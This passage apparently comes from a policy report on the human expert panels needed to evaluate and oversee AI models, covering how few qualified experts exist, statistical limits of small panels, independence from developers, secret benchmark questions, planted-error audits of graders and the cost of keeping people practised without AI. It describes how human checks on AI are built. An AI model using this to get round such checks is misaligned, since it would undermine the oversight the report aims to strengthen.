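Testers can find large numbers of people. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor, a recruiter for AI companies, pays about 30,000 people by the hour and wants to expand enormously. Most of this demand is for training models, so testers have to compete with the companies training them for the best people.

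A small pool of experts may or may not be enough, depending on how skilled the panel has to be. Esposito and Zhang believe that only about 1% of a profession can write questions hard enough to separate the best models, because this takes deep knowledge of the field, an understanding of how AI fails and skill at designing tests. They did not measure this share. That standard is clearly too strict for much other work. Physicians still in training graded medical answers much as senior colleagues did, and physicists found faults in questions that they might not have been able to answer themselves.

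Suppose a check needs a panel of 24 experts from the top 1% of a specialty with 3,000 members. Only 30 people qualify, so 80% of them would have to agree to serve. If only a third are willing, available and independent of the developer, the panel will have ten members. Higher pay could persuade some of the others, but it cannot increase the number of people with that level of expertise for many years. If the top 10% were good enough, there would be 300 candidates, and a third of them would be 100 people.

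Small losses of skill would hurt the strict panel most. If ability in the specialty follows a bell curve and everyone's ability falls by a quarter of a standard deviation, the number of people who meet the old top-1% standard drops from 30 to 15, and the number who meet the old top-10% standard drops from 300 to about 188. The top-1% group would shrink less if the best people lost less skill than their colleagues, as they might, perhaps because they practise more.

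A tester could use a panel of ten experts and accept more uncertainty. If none of 24 randomly chosen experts gives a model the top danger rating, the tester can be fairly sure that fewer than 12% of all suitable experts would. With ten experts, that limit rises to 26%. This may be enough for one decision, but not if the developer must test several models a year and the same ten people are always busy.

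Outside reviewers also need to be independent of the developers, which narrows the pool further. According to the World Economic Forum article, the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the companies it regulates. A specialty could have enough experts for the developers but none left for an outside review.

### What each check would need

For exams, testers would need to keep the worked solutions and the reasons for disputed answers along with the answer keys, so that a successor can check an answer without reconstructing an argument that only its author knew. Audits should also include some questions where a model's answer matched the key, to catch cases where both are wrong.

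Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping a benchmark's current questions secret while publishing how it is run, who its experts are and how its owners test for leaks. They also want public funding, since a benchmark's owner receives only part of its benefit. If an update would cost $3 million and be worth a total of $10 million to the people who rely on the scores, an owner who receives a fifth of that benefit would lose $1 million by paying for it. Esposito's employer would gain from public funding, but the argument does not depend on that.

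For graded work, the most useful safeguard is a set of answers whose correctness good experts have already determined without seeing any AI output. Testers can mix these into each new round of grading to measure s and a over time. If 100 of the answers are wrong, good experts would accept about five of them, and experts who rely on AI would accept about 50. Grading those 100 answers at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours. The errors must be as subtle as those current models make.

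Experts should also record their own judgement before they see an AI's. The design of the grading form can affect how many errors get corrected. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who had to supply a correction whenever they rejected an AI's label left more of its errors in place. They also made fewer needless corrections, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). A tester who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the increase in accepted errors.

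A shared panel of specialists would help red-teaming more than a larger archive would. Several developers and governments could pay the same vetted specialists, who would then have steady work and no reason to favour one company. Newcomers could learn by sitting in on the sessions, since the full transcripts are too sensitive to publish. A handful of people who know both the mathematics and Lean might be enough for proofs.

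Human baselines depend on people who can still work without AI, so someone has to pay for them to practice doing so. The World Economic Forum article argues that institutions should require this practice rather than rely on each person's good intentions. It also says overseers should have to show that they can competently overrule the system, not just be present.

If a panel of 24 worked without AI for two eight-hour days a month, it would spend 4,608 hours a year doing so, which would cost about $548,000 at TasteVal's rate of $119 an hour. The panel could stay in practice by using 3,200 of those hours to produce the baselines needed for 50 long tasks. Nobody has shown that two days a month is enough to preserve the ability to judge AI's work, but regular tests with planted errors would show whether the panel was getting worse at this.
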